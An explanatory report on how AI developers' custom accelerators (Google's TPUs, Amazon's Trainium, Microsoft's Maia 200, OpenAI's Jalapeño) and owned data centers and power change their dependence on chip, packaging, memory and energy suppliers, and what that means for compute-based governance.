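# How far custom chips and private power free AI developers from outside suppliers

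## What vertical integration covers and why outside leverage matters

Vertical integration means that a company takes over work it used to buy from suppliers. An AI developer does this when it designs its own chips, builds its own data center or generates its own electricity, and by 2026 the largest developers were doing or planning some of each. This affects both costs and who can hold a developer back. Outside leverage is the ability of a supplier, government or community to change a developer's conduct by withholding something the developer needs. A developer might reduce that leverage each time it drops a supplier.

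Five companies matter most. Google runs a search engine and a cloud business, develops the Gemini models, and owns more AI computing power than any other company, most of it in chips it designs, called TPUs. Amazon rents out computing through its cloud arm, AWS, and offers customers its own AI chip, Trainium. Microsoft, whose cloud has carried much of OpenAI's work, introduced a chip called Maia 200 in January 2026. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, rents almost all of its computing power from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). It unveiled its first chip, Jalapeño, in June 2026. xAI makes the Grok models and owns the Colossus data centers in and near Memphis, Tennessee. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026, so both names now refer to the same sites. Google, Amazon and Microsoft are also hyperscalers, the few companies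 that own cloud data centers on the largest scale.

### From chip design to a running model

AI developers train and run their models on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic this requires. Nvidia sells the best-known kind, the GPU, to anyone who can pay. A custom accelerator is one that a company designs or commissions for its own use. For both kinds, engineers lay out the circuits with specialized software and send the finished design to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. This handover is called tape-out. The most important foundry is TSMC, in Taiwan. It prints circuits onto silicon discs called wafers, using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light for the finest features. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines.

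A fast processor needs fast memory beside it, such as high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all HBM. Advanced packaging joins the stacks and the processor into one unit. Server makers mount these units on boards, fit the boards into racks, and link the racks with networking equipment so that thousands of processors can work on one job. The racks stand in a data center, a building designed mainly to supply electricity and remove heat. The electricity comes from the public grid or from on-site generators (behind-the-meter power), which need fuel, often natural gas from a pipeline. A developer needs all of this to train a model, by adjusting its internal numbers on large amounts of data, or to run the finished model for users (inference).

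*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes the supply chain as a network rather than a line, and individual chips fit this description. OpenAI designed Jalapeño, but Broadcom turned the design into silicon and supplies the networking, while Celestica supplies boards and racks (OpenAI, 2026). The first systems will go into data centers owned by Microsoft and other partners. TSMC manufactures Microsoft's Maia 200, which Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models.

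Some steps in this network have many providers and some have one. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares them using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which squares each provider's share of a market, adds the squares and multiplies by 10,000, so a market with one seller scores 10,000. US antitrust agencies call anything above 1,800 highly concentrated. Cloud computing scores 1,410 and HBM 4,174. Advanced packaging scores 8,100, because TSMC does about 90 percent of it, and EUV lithography scores 10,000. A step is a chokepoint if it has so few providers that one of them can hold up everything after it. On Akimitsu's figures, a developer that stops renting from a cloud company, and later stops buying finished chips, ends up dealing directly with the sellers who are hardest to replace.

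### Why the companies integrate

The most obvious reason to develop custom chips is to save money. Chip sellers charge well above what a chip costs to make, and hyperscalers buy chips in enormous numbers. In a 2026 letter to shareholders, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy predicted that Trainium would eventually save the company tens of billions of dollars a year in capital spending. He also expected it to add several percentage points to the operating margin, compared with running inference on other companies' chips. Microsoft's *Maia 200* reports that the chip delivers 30 percent more performance per dollar than the newest hardware already in Microsoft's fleet. Both companies are describing their own products, but the sums are large enough to explain the effort even if the figures are somewhat generous.

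A custom chip can also lower the price a company pays for the chips it still buys. Friar, who runs OpenAI's finances, writes in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (2026) that a credible choice between suppliers helps OpenAI "maintain pricing discipline". The same essay names ten outside companies that OpenAI has relied on for chips, data centers or energy. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) points out that OpenAI still depends heavily on Nvidia and others for training new models, because Jalapeño is not designed for that work.

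Scarcity is another problem. Jassy told shareholders that AWS could have grown faster in 2025 with more capacity to sell. SpaceX warned investors in its share prospectus that its suppliers also serve its competitors and might put those competitors first, raise prices at short notice or deliver late. It presents Terafab, a chip-manufacturing project with Tesla and Intel, as protection against future chip shortages.

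Of these reasons, xAI's history best illustrates speed. According to the prospectus, the first cluster of Colossus came online in 122 days and the first cluster of Colossus II in 91 days, against an industry benchmark of about two years for a new 100-megawatt data center. The comparison is slightly biased in xAI's favor because the first cluster went into the shell of an existing factory, while the benchmark assumes an empty field. Even so, a gap of that size can decide which developer trains the next large model first.

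Executives also talk about control, by which they mean control over cost, performance and supply. Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's chip work, said that Jalapeño "gives OpenAI full stack control". Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said that companies hoping to lead in AI should not rely on a third party's GPU, though his company earns its money by helping developers build the alternative. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reported both remarks. No company in these statements gives escape from government control as a reason to integrate. A company would hardly advertise that motive to investors, but integration can reduce outside leverage whatever the motive. A developer that installs gas turbines because the grid connection is slow also removes the local utility's ability to switch it off.

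### Computing power as a point of control

People who worry about AI safety care about what developers need from outside suppliers because it could give outsiders leverage over a dangerous project. A leading project might become dangerous because of what its models can do or because its owners are reckless. If persuasion failed, outsiders could try to stop the project by withholding those supplies.

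*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains why outsiders would have to act early. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, but the finished model can run on only a few, and anyone who holds it can copy it. Nobody could reliably confirm that every copy was gone. The best opportunity to restrain a project therefore comes while it still needs industrial-scale hardware and electricity.

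*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for using hardware in this way. Five of its nineteen authors were then at OpenAI. Building an AI model takes data, algorithms, skilled people and computing power, or "compute". The paper argues that compute is the easiest of these to govern because it has four properties.

- **It is detectable.** A cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, large when the paper appeared, drew more than 25 megawatts. SpaceX now puts its Colossus sites at about one gigawatt, forty times as much. Such places need permits, power lines and cooling plant, and satellites can photograph them.
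- **It is excludable.** Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, in the last resort by unplugging it. Published algorithms are different. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption method, and failed.
- **It is quantifiable.** An inspector can count chips and look up their performance, whereas no comparable measure exists for the talent of a research team.
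- **Its supply chain is concentrated.** A handful of companies control the critical steps, and newcomers cannot join them quickly. EUV machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

Sastry and colleagues conclude that governments could use compute to see who is building what, to steer chips toward some uses and away from others, and to enforce rules. They caution that an inspector who finds a data center still can't tell which programs run inside, and that a government could abuse any control strong enough to stop a reckless developer. They recommend leaving small-scale computing alone.

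Of the four properties, vertical integration mainly affects excludability. A gigawatt site is just as visible, and its chips just as countable, when the developer owns it. Sastry and colleagues observed that AI developers more commonly rented chips than owned them, which meant a cloud company could cut off their access. A developer that owns the building and the chips controls that access itself, so outsiders have to rely on withholding fuel, spare parts or the next delivery of chips.

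How far back they can reach depends on the fourth property, the concentration of advanced chipmaking, which may not last. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that all such schemes rely on this concentration, which China is investing heavily to escape. A developer that owned a chip factory would also reduce it. Barnett considers new chips much easier to track than chips already sold because so few plants make them.

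Better algorithms also limit the leverage of chip suppliers, regardless of how much of the supply chain a developer owns. Barnett cites estimates that they cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Even at the low end, a developer that received no new chips for a year but kept pace with research could get as much out of its existing chips as it would previously have got from three times as many. Withholding chips therefore delays a developer, but the length of the delay is uncertain.

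### Three degrees of control and a test of leverage

A developer can "have" an input in different ways. It may own the input and need nobody's further consent to use it. It may hold a long contract, which gives it a legal claim on future deliveries. That claim is valuable in a shortage but much less so if a government forbids the delivery. Or it may buy as needed, and then it can count only on what has already arrived.

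SpaceX does all three at once. It owns the Colossus data centers. It has multi-year commitments to cloud companies that it cannot cancel and must pay for even if it doesn't use the capacity. It buys all its GPUs by individual purchase order, with no long-term contract with its chip suppliers. So although SpaceX calls its AI platform "highly vertically integrated", it has little assurance of future supplies of the input it needs most. Owning one step also doesn't secure the next. SpaceX's prospectus also acknowledges that its data centers rely significantly on gas turbines, which cannot run without a supply of gas.

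An outsider's leverage over the buyers of an input depends more on quantity than on price. Akimitsu shows this with a standard result from cost theory. For a small change, the percentage rise in a product's cost equals the percentage rise in an input's price multiplied by that input's share of the cost. Suppose that gallium, a metal used in chipmaking, made up a thousandth of a chip's cost. A 10 percent rise in its price would then add a hundredth of one percent to the chip's cost, which no buyer would notice. But if the chip needs gallium and none is available, nobody can make the chip at any price. China, which produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, required export licenses for it in 2023 and banned its export to the United States in 2024.

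How much leverage an input gives outsiders therefore depends on who can withhold it, how long the developer's reserves last, and how long a replacement takes. Leverage is strong when replacement takes much longer than the reserves last. If the reserves last until a replacement arrives, a refusal to supply is an inconvenience. Installed chips keep working without the manufacturer's help, and Amazon expects its own chips to remain useful for five to six years, so a refusal to supply new chips stops a developer's growth long before it stops its operations.

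In an invented example, a developer runs 200,000 accelerators at one site and adds 10,000 a month, all from a single foundry. It has 30,000 more in a warehouse. Its turbines burn gas from one pipeline, and on-site tanks hold two days' fuel. It also keeps a six-month supply of spare cooling pumps.

| Input | Who can withhold it | Reserves last | Replacement takes | Result of a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
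| New accelerators | The foundry | 3 months | 24 months, to move the design to another foundry | 21 months without growth |
| Gas | The pipeline company | 2 days | 12 months, to connect a second pipeline | Almost 12 months without power |
| Cooling pumps | The pump maker | 6 months | 2 months, to buy from another maker | None |

The pump maker has no leverage. The foundry can keep the developer at 230,000 accelerators for 21 months while its rivals grow, and the pipeline company can shut down all of those accelerators on the third day. If the developer connects a second pipeline before any dispute begins, it can replace the first company's gas in hours, and that company loses its leverage. But a regulator with authority over both pipelines can still stop the site once the tanks run dry.

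## Custom accelerators: what the developer designs and what its partners still do

A developer that designs its own accelerator decides what the chip should do and how, which is the part of Nvidia's work that depends most on knowing AI models. It seldom does the rest itself. Design partners such as Broadcom turn its plans into a layout that a foundry can manufacture, and they usually order the finished chips from the foundry as well. The developer therefore swaps one supplier for another, and it gains independence only if the new supplier is easier to replace than Nvidia was.

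### How a custom accelerator gets made

*The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) divides the making of a chip into thirteen stages, and the developer does most of the work in the early ones. Its engineers decide what the chip is for and set targets for speed, power and size. They then design the architecture, which determines how many arithmetic units the chip has and how data moves between those units and memory.

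An AI developer's experience is most useful at this point. A language model answers a request in two phases. During prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt, and its arithmetic speed determines how long this takes. During decode, it produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and spends much of the phase waiting for data from memory. Some operators give each phase its own pool of chips. OpenAI designed Jalapeño to do both because the balance between the phases keeps shifting, which would leave chips in the wrong pool idle, according to *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026). To shorten the waits, OpenAI divided the chip into 64 slices, each with its own portion of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*.

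In the next step, logic design, engineers write register-transfer-level (RTL) code, which specifies what each circuit does at every tick of the chip's clock. Wong and colleagues estimate that in most modern designs the team writes only 20 to 30 percent of this code from scratch. Much of the rest consists of licensed, ready-made blocks, such as processor cores from Arm or memory controllers from Synopsys. Checking the code can take up to 70 percent of a project's effort, because a mistake that reaches the factory delays the chip by months. The developer and its partners do all this with software from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, three companies that every advanced chip depends on.

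Most developers hand their design to a partner for physical implementation. In this stage, software converts the RTL into logic gates, and engineers place the gates on the silicon, wire them together and check that every signal arrives on time. Broadcom did this work for Jalapeño. Some hyperscalers are moving toward customer-owned tooling, in which the customer does the physical implementation itself and deals directly with the foundry.

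The chip also needs interface circuits, which turn its internal data into fast electrical signals that can cross a board or a cable. Thousands of accelerators can work on one job only if these links are fast enough, and few companies design the circuits well. Broadcom is one of them, but Wong and colleagues describe its circuits as an option for customers who let Broadcom handle the rest of the chip. A developer that leaves Broadcom may therefore lose access to the circuits as well as the engineers.

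At tape-out the foundry receives a file of several gigabytes that describes every layer of the chip. From this it makes masks, the stencils through which light prints the circuits. An advanced set of masks costs tens of millions of dollars, and the wafers then spend three to four months in the factory. The first version, A0, rarely goes into production. Engineers test it, correct its faults and pay for new masks. OpenAI's published results for Jalapeño come from A0. The next version, B0, was still in the factory in August 2026, and Shan and colleagues put its performance per watt roughly 25 percent higher.

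A finished chip is of little use without kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's basic operations. Nvidia's customers have years' worth of kernels written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and the effort of rewriting them has long been a reason to stay. A developer with a custom chip writes the kernels itself, and AI has already made this much easier. According to OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), within two months its engineers used Codex, the company's coding tool, to get good performance from three models that were not in the original plan for the Jalapeño chip. For selected parts of one model, the AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by human experts.

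Shan and colleagues call Nvidia's software advantage "potentially dead". That may be right for a company that has an excellent coding model and serves only its own models. But a cloud company also rents chips to thousands of customers who have written software for Nvidia's hardware, and it can't rewrite their programs.

### Google's TPUs

Google has the oldest of the five companies' programs. It began using TPUs in its data centers in 2015 and trains its Gemini models on TPUs. The eighth generation comes in two versions: TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i for inference. Training needs very large groups of chips that exchange data constantly, while inference needs fast memory and short delays, so a company that buys as many chips as Google can justify a separate design for each.

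Google designs the architecture of its TPUs and writes the software. For most of the program's history, Broadcom has done the physical implementation and supplied the interface circuits. The two companies have a long-term agreement for future TPUs that reportedly runs to 2031. More recently, Google added MediaTek, a Taiwanese company best known for phone processors, as another design partner.

MediaTek gives Google some of the bargaining power against Broadcom that TPUs give it against Nvidia. Google should also be able to replace Broadcom faster, since MediaTek's engineers will already know how a TPU works. The change would still take time, because a TPU laid out around Broadcom's circuits would need different interface circuits, a new layout and another tape-out before MediaTek could deliver it.

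### Amazon's Trainium and Microsoft's Maia

Amazon bought Annapurna Labs, an Israeli chip designer, in 2015, and that team designs Trainium. For physical design, Amazon has used Marvell, an American chip company, and Alchip, a Taiwanese firm that specializes in such work for other companies. Because Amazon has worked with two firms, it has depended less on either than Google has on Broadcom.

Despite its name, Amazon's Trainium chip handles inference as well as training. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has trained on it at large scale. This is better evidence of Amazon's independence than any specification, because Anthropic is an outside developer that had other chips available and still used Trainium for its most important work.

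Microsoft is much further behind. It announced its first Maia chip in 2023. Maia 200 is an inference chip, so it doesn't replace the GPUs that train models. Shan and colleagues write that the custom chip programs at Microsoft and Meta, the owner of Facebook, have not succeeded, although both started well before OpenAI's. They argue from this that avoiding Nvidia's prices isn't enough to make a program succeed. This judgment is harsh on Maia 200, which Microsoft does use, but the small number of Maia chips supports it.

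### OpenAI's Jalapeño

OpenAI reported that Jalapeño went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, and it believes no advanced chip of this kind has ever been developed faster. TechTime's *This May Be the Fastest ASIC Development Cycle Ever Achieved* gives 18 to 24 months as typical for an advanced chip. The two figures probably cover different work. ServeTheHome (2026), which covered OpenAI's talk at the Hot Chips conference in August, dates the nine months from the first RTL code, after architects have normally done much of their work. Shan and colleagues count about sixteen months, from the first hires in mid-2024 to tape-out in November 2025. That is very fast for a new team's first chip but only slightly below the usual range.

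OpenAI planned to begin deployment by the end of 2026, thirteen months after tape-out, and Shan and colleagues expect most of the output at the end of 2027. At OpenAI's pace, a company with no chip team needs about two and a half years to deploy its first chips and roughly three and a half to have them in large numbers.

#### What OpenAI's models contributed

In November 2026 OpenAI described how its models had improved the arithmetic circuits of its Jalapeño chip. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026), gives the details. The work began in early 2025 with GPT-4o, a weak model by the standards of late 2026. One redesigned multiplier was about 15 percent smaller and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. OpenAI estimates that such changes reduced circuit area by about 13 percent in the chip's vector unit and about 10 percent in its matrix unit, which multiplies the large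 tables of numbers in a model. Engineers confirmed the improvements on finished chips. In August, Shan and colleagues had reported reductions of 8 percent for the vector unit and 10 percent for the matrix unit.

These gains are useful because a matrix unit that is a tenth smaller leaves room for about a tenth more arithmetic on the same silicon. But the gains don't by themselves explain how a newcomer matched Nvidia. Shan and colleagues give more credit to a team that designed the chip and its software together and had no older products to stay compatible with.

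Companies that sell chips can also use AI to help design them. OpenAI's models rewrote RTL code for parts of the flagship GPU made by AMD, Nvidia's main rival, and improved a combined measure of power, performance and area by up to 14 percent. OpenAI equates this to a year of ordinary design progress in less than five months. AMD has put some of the changes into a chip it recently sent for manufacture. AI-assisted design may therefore do little to change the gap between custom chips and bought ones.

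It also leaves developers dependent on design software. Uko (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design* that the two companies are building a model to operate such tools. Engineers would therefore still need the tools. A design model also can't shorten most of the schedule. If AI had halved the nine months from RTL to tape-out, OpenAI would have saved four or five months out of roughly thirty. Manufacturing, testing and the slow increase in production would have taken just as long.

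#### The Hot Chips results

OpenAI compared Jalapeño with Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 on InferenceX, a public test from SemiAnalysis, the research firm that Shan and colleagues write for. Across three models, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak output and completed requests in roughly a quarter to three fifths of the time. On DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, it processed 19,641 tokens per second per kilowatt, against 11,781 for GB300. The comparison uses the makers' power ratings, which are 700 watts for Jalapeño and 1,200 and 1,400 watts for the Nvidia chips. Jalapeño never drew more than 550 watts for long in these tests, but the Nvidia chips may also have run below their ratings.

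OpenAI also published much larger ratios, up to 104 to 1, but these are a poor guide to ordinary service. They compare the two systems at the fastest response speed the Nvidia system can give an individual user, where it produces very little output per kilowatt.

Shan and colleagues watched some of the tests in OpenAI's laboratory, but OpenAI supplied all the numbers. Each test was a single exchange with a long prompt and a short answer, which is easier to tune for than the many-step work of an AI agent. Nvidia's newer Rubin, which was already reaching customers while OpenAI had only samples, is the fairer comparison. Shan and colleagues still put Jalapeño ahead of Rubin's July results in output per megawatt and about level in output per dollar. Rubin used speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them together, and Jalapeño did not.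 The technique cuts the cost of each token by a factor of three to five, so OpenAI still has a good deal to gain from adding it.

The efficiency also affects how much leverage outside suppliers have over OpenAI. Shan and colleagues write that data center power, not money or floor space, currently limits OpenAI. A chip that does 1.5 times as much work per watt lets OpenAI serve 50% more users without requesting more power from a utility.

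Jalapeño looks less suited to training than to running finished models. It reaches 13.4 petaFLOPS (thousand trillion operations per second) with four-bit numbers. These are precise enough to run many finished models, but Tom's Hardware doubts that they are precise enough for training, which depends on many tiny adjustments that rounding can erase. With eight-bit numbers, the chip drops to 3.4 petaFLOPS, about a third of the figure that Tom's Hardware lists for Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra.

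#### Partners in the rack, and the state of deployment

A Jalapeño rack holds 128 accelerators, and other companies make most of what surrounds them. Besides Celestica's boards, each rack contains about ten Broadcom switch chips, according to Shan and colleagues. A second rack beside it holds AMD processors that manage the work. TSMC manufactures the accelerators, and Samsung probably supplies their HBM. Even if OpenAI stopped buying Nvidia GPUs, it would still need each of these companies to complete a rack.

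As of early December 2026, OpenAI had not announced that Jalapeño was serving users. It was gathering reliability data with data center companies, which Shan and colleagues expected to continue through January. Its next goal was 100 megawatts. The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips in SB Energy* reported talks about a larger site, where OpenAI would put about 300 megawatts of the chips in a building leased from a company majority-owned by SoftBank, the Japanese investment group. Each pair of racks needs about 160 kilowatts, so 300 megawatts could supply at most 1,875 pairs, or 240,000 chips, and fewer if some of that power goes to cooling.

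### xAI and Tesla's chips

xAI has no accelerator of its own in service. Its Colossus data centers run on Nvidia GPUs, which makes it the most exposed of the five companies to a refusal by Nvidia. The nearest thing to an alternative is at Tesla, the carmaker that Elon Musk also runs. Tesla designs two chips, AI5 and AI6, mainly to drive cars and control robots. Samsung has a $16.5 billion contract to manufacture AI6 in Texas.

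Musk has said that these chips will be excellent for inference and at least fairly good for training. They might well run Grok, but training is a much bigger step because a chip in a car works almost alone, while a training chip has to exchange data with thousands of others. xAI would need high-speed links, switches and kernels that cars don't use. Tesla also has its own shareholders and wants the chips for its own products. The planned Terafab factory could ease a shortage, but it wouldn't make a car chip any better suited to training.

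### How much of the price a custom design removes

Gross margin is the share of a sale price that remains after the cost of making the product. Nvidia's has recently been around 75 percent, so a GPU that costs $10,000 to make sells for about $40,000. A developer with its own design pays its design partner's margin instead. Shan and colleagues describe Broadcom's margins as lower than Nvidia's, though still high. Broadcom doesn't publish a figure for custom accelerators, and its company-wide margin is a poor substitute because it includes a very profitable software business. The table therefore uses three assumed margins for a chip that also costs $10,000 to make.

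| Partner's gross margin (assumed) | Price to the developer | Saving against $40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | $20,000 | 50 percent |
| 60 percent | $25,000 | 37.5 percent |
| 70 percent | $33,333 | 17 percent |

If Nvidia's margin is *n* and the partner's is *b*, both as fractions, the saving is 1 − (1 − *n*)/(1 − *b*). Most of the saving disappears if the partner can charge nearly as much as Nvidia, which is a good reason for Google to want MediaTek as well as Broadcom.

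The developer must also pay for the design. Wong and colleagues put the cost of designing a new chip in the hundreds of millions of dollars. If it is $500 million and the partner's margin is 60 percent, the developer saves $15,000 on each chip and recovers the design cost after about 33,000 chips. If it buys 240,000, as many as the SB Energy site could hold, it saves $3.1 billion after design costs. A company that needs only 20,000 would lose money. Custom accelerators therefore suit hyperscalers and the largest developers.

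The example assumes that the two chips do equal work, which overstates the value of a weak design and understates that of a good one. It also treats the $10,000 as fixed, although part of it is profit for the foundry and the memory makers, which the developer would still pay if it changed design partners.

### How much of each fleet is in-house

Epoch AI estimates that TPUs made up about three quarters of Google's computing power at the end of 2025, and that Amazon's own chips made up roughly half of Amazon's. Microsoft relied mostly on Nvidia, with a small amount from AMD. Epoch leaves out Microsoft's own Maia chips because Microsoft makes so few, which means Epoch's figure of zero for Microsoft's in-house share is slightly too low.

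These shares are estimates derived from other estimates. Epoch AI first estimates how many chips of each type exist, then uses analysts' figures and companies' capital spending to divide them among owners. For xAI, it works from the capacity of the company's data centers instead. To add up different chips, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100. The conversion is based on the chips' maximum speeds when calculating with eight-bit numbers. Epoch AI warns that the conversion ignores differences in memory and software and is most accurate for training.

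An inference chip such as Jalapeño would score poorly on that measure, which ignores how well it serves users with four-bit numbers. With eight-bit numbers, an H100 manages about 2 petaFLOPS and Jalapeño 3.4, so Jalapeño would count as only 1.7 H100s. The measure still gives a sense of scale. The 240,000 chips that might go into the SB Energy site would equal about 410,000 H100s, while Microsoft alone owned the equivalent of nearly 3.5 million at the end of 2025. Jalapeño could take over a useful part of OpenAI's inference in 2027, but it won't replace most of the Nvidia hardware that OpenAI rents.

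### Who could do without Nvidia

If Nvidia stopped all deliveries to one of the five companies, the company's installed GPUs would keep working, so the question is whether it could keep growing and train its next model.

Google could keep training large models without Nvidia, since it trains Gemini on TPUs and already gets most of its capacity from them. The loss would mainly hurt its cloud business, where some customers insist on Nvidia hardware. Amazon could probably keep training large models on Trainium, but it would lose the supplier of about half its fleet, and its cloud customers are at least as attached to Nvidia as Google's are. It would grow much more slowly until Marvell, Alchip and the factories that make the chips could deliver more.

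Microsoft and OpenAI could run a growing share of finished models on Maia and Jalapeño, but neither chip is built for training. For that, OpenAI's best substitute is another seller. AMD has agreed to supply it with GPUs for 6 gigawatts of capacity, and OpenAI expected the first of the new systems in the second half of 2026. It has also signed with Cerebras, which makes unusually large AI chips. Those contracts make OpenAI more independent in training than Jalapeño does, although they replace one outside supplier with others. OpenAI also plans to keep deploying Nvidia's accelerators for inference, and TechInsights, in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, expects it to move mainly new or heavily used models to its own chip. xAI would be in the worst position, because it would have to train on the chips already installed at Colossus until it had qualified AMD's chips or found another seller.

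### How far Broadcom has taken Nvidia's place

Google has relied on Broadcom for years, somewhat as other developers rely on Nvidia. For OpenAI, Broadcom is a second powerful supplier alongside Nvidia, because it implements OpenAI's accelerator and makes the switches that connect accelerators. Amazon uses other partners for Trainium, and xAI has no custom accelerator. A refusal by Broadcom would therefore affect two of the leading developers at once but leave others largely unaffected.

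Broadcom's hold on its customers is weaker than Nvidia's in one respect. A company that loses access to Nvidia's GPUs is left with no chip design, whereas Google owns the TPU architecture and OpenAI owns Jalapeño's. Either could take its architecture and RTL to MediaTek, Marvell or Alchip. The new partner would have to find other interface circuits, lay out the chip again, tape it out, wait for the factory to make it and test the result. Jalapeño took nine months from RTL to tape-out, and OpenAI allowed another thirteen before deployment. An experienced partner with finished RTL might be faster, but the change would still take one to two years.

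That is much longer than any likely stock of spare chips would last, so Broadcom has real leverage over growth. Google has reduced that leverage by bringing in MediaTek before any dispute arose. OpenAI is well into developing a second generation of Jalapeño and has started on a third. Changing partners between generations costs less, because the engineers have to draw a new layout anyway. Whichever partner OpenAI chooses would most likely send the design to TSMC.

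## Wafers, packaging and memory: the suppliers every design still shares

TSMC makes the processors for Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium, Microsoft's Maia 200 and OpenAI's Jalapeño. It also joins most of them to their memory, which comes from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. A developer that replaces a GPU with its own chip still needs wafers, room on a packaging line and stacks of memory, usually from the factories that supply Nvidia. Tesla's AI6, which Samsung will make in Texas, is an exception.

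### Leading-edge wafers at TSMC

Foundries label each generation of their manufacturing process in nanometers. A lower number means a newer process that fits more circuits into the same area, though the number no longer measures any part of the chip. Most current accelerators use TSMC's 3- or 5-nanometer processes. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a typical price of $20,000 for a 3-nanometer wafer, which yields dozens of accelerator dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. It assumes that TSMC has 85 to 95 percent of the world's capacity at 5 nanometers and below.

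Wafers were not the tightest constraint on accelerator production in 2024 and 2025. Accelerators took about a tenth of advanced wafer capacity in 2025, and much of the rest went to phones, PCs and networking equipment. Apple alone probably used more 3-nanometer wafers than Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon put into accelerators. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) points out that an AI company short of wafers could outbid other buyers, while one short of packaging or memory had to wait for new capacity.

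That option is narrowing because so many new chips use the same process. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* lists Google's TPU v7, Amazon's Trainium3, Meta's MTIA, the Vera processor in Nvidia's Rubin racks and several networking chips, all on 3 nanometers. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in November 2025 that the company had about a third of the advanced capacity its customers wanted. In June 2026 he told shareholders that TSMC would need years to satisfy its American customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs*. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced capacity in September, and that Amazon's chip designers had obtained more 3-nanometer capacity after sending more designs for manufacture.

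TSMC is adding 3-nanometer lines in Taiwan and Arizona and converting some older Taiwanese lines. In *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*, LaPedus (2026) quotes an analyst at TD Cowen, an investment bank, who says TSMC's capital spending is expected to be up to $60 billion in 2026 and $100 billion in 2028. Money may not be enough, because the same analyst thinks TSMC could get only 38 EUV machines in 2027, although it wants about 45.

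### Advanced packaging

TSMC's packaging method, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), places the processor and its memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of very fine wiring. Ordinary packaging can't fit enough connections between processor and memory. The interposer sits on a substrate, which connects the package to the circuit board. TSMC assembles the packages on wafers, so the industry counts packaging capacity in wafers per month.

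Analysts put that capacity at about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and about 70,000 at the end of 2025. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) estimates 130,000 for the end of 2026 and describes a plan for 260,000 by 2028. These figures overstate the growth in finished accelerators, because the packages are getting bigger. TSMC's largest packages now cover about 5.5 times the area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and the company is developing versions that cover 9 and 14 times that area. If TSMC processed twice as many wafers but each package were twice as large, it would ship about as many accelerators as before, though more powerful ones.

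Bigger packages also take longer to assemble and test, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Drágulhat a TSMC fejlett chipcsomagolása* (2026). A new packaging plant needs three years to reach full output, so a plant that TSMC starts at the end of 2026 will add little capacity before 2028. Chen (2026) found in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* that packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive.

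Accounts of how bad the shortage still is differ. *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* (techsoda) reports that the research firm TrendForce expected the gap between supply and demand to shrink from 20 to 10 percent during 2026. Wei called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" in July, Wang (2026) reports in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*. Both may be right, since a 10 percent gap still leaves some customers without the chips they ordered.

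### High-bandwidth memory

HBM is a stack of DRAM dies connected by wires that run vertically through the silicon. DRAM is the ordinary working memory of computers, so HBM competes for factory space with memory for PCs and servers. SK Hynix took 57 percent of HBM revenue in the last quarter of 2025. The bank UBS expects it to supply about 70 percent of the newest type, HBM4, for Nvidia's Rubin, although techsoda reports that Nvidia has approved all three HBM makers.

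Demand for HBM has grown faster than the number of accelerators because each new chip carries more of it. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes, the later H200 has 141 and the B300 has 288. In Epoch AI's *AI chip component cost shares*, memory rises from 52 percent of the component cost of leading accelerators at the start of 2024 to 63 percent at the end of 2025. The processor dies, the part a custom design changes most, stay at 13 to 14 percent.

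A developer can't easily design a chip that avoids reliance on HBM suppliers, because less HBM or slower memory would often leave the chip's arithmetic units idle during decode.

### ASML's machines and their optics

Chipmakers use ASML's EUV machines to make both advanced memory and processors. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* records sales of 44 EUV systems in 2024 and 48 in 2025. Four of the 48 were high-NA machines, a newer type that prints finer features, and the rest were standard low-NA machines. ASML's *Transcript video Q2 2026* (2026) gives a target of about 65 low-NA machines for 2026. The company plans 30 percent more for 2027, or roughly 85, and is studying a further 30 percent increase for 2028, to about 110.

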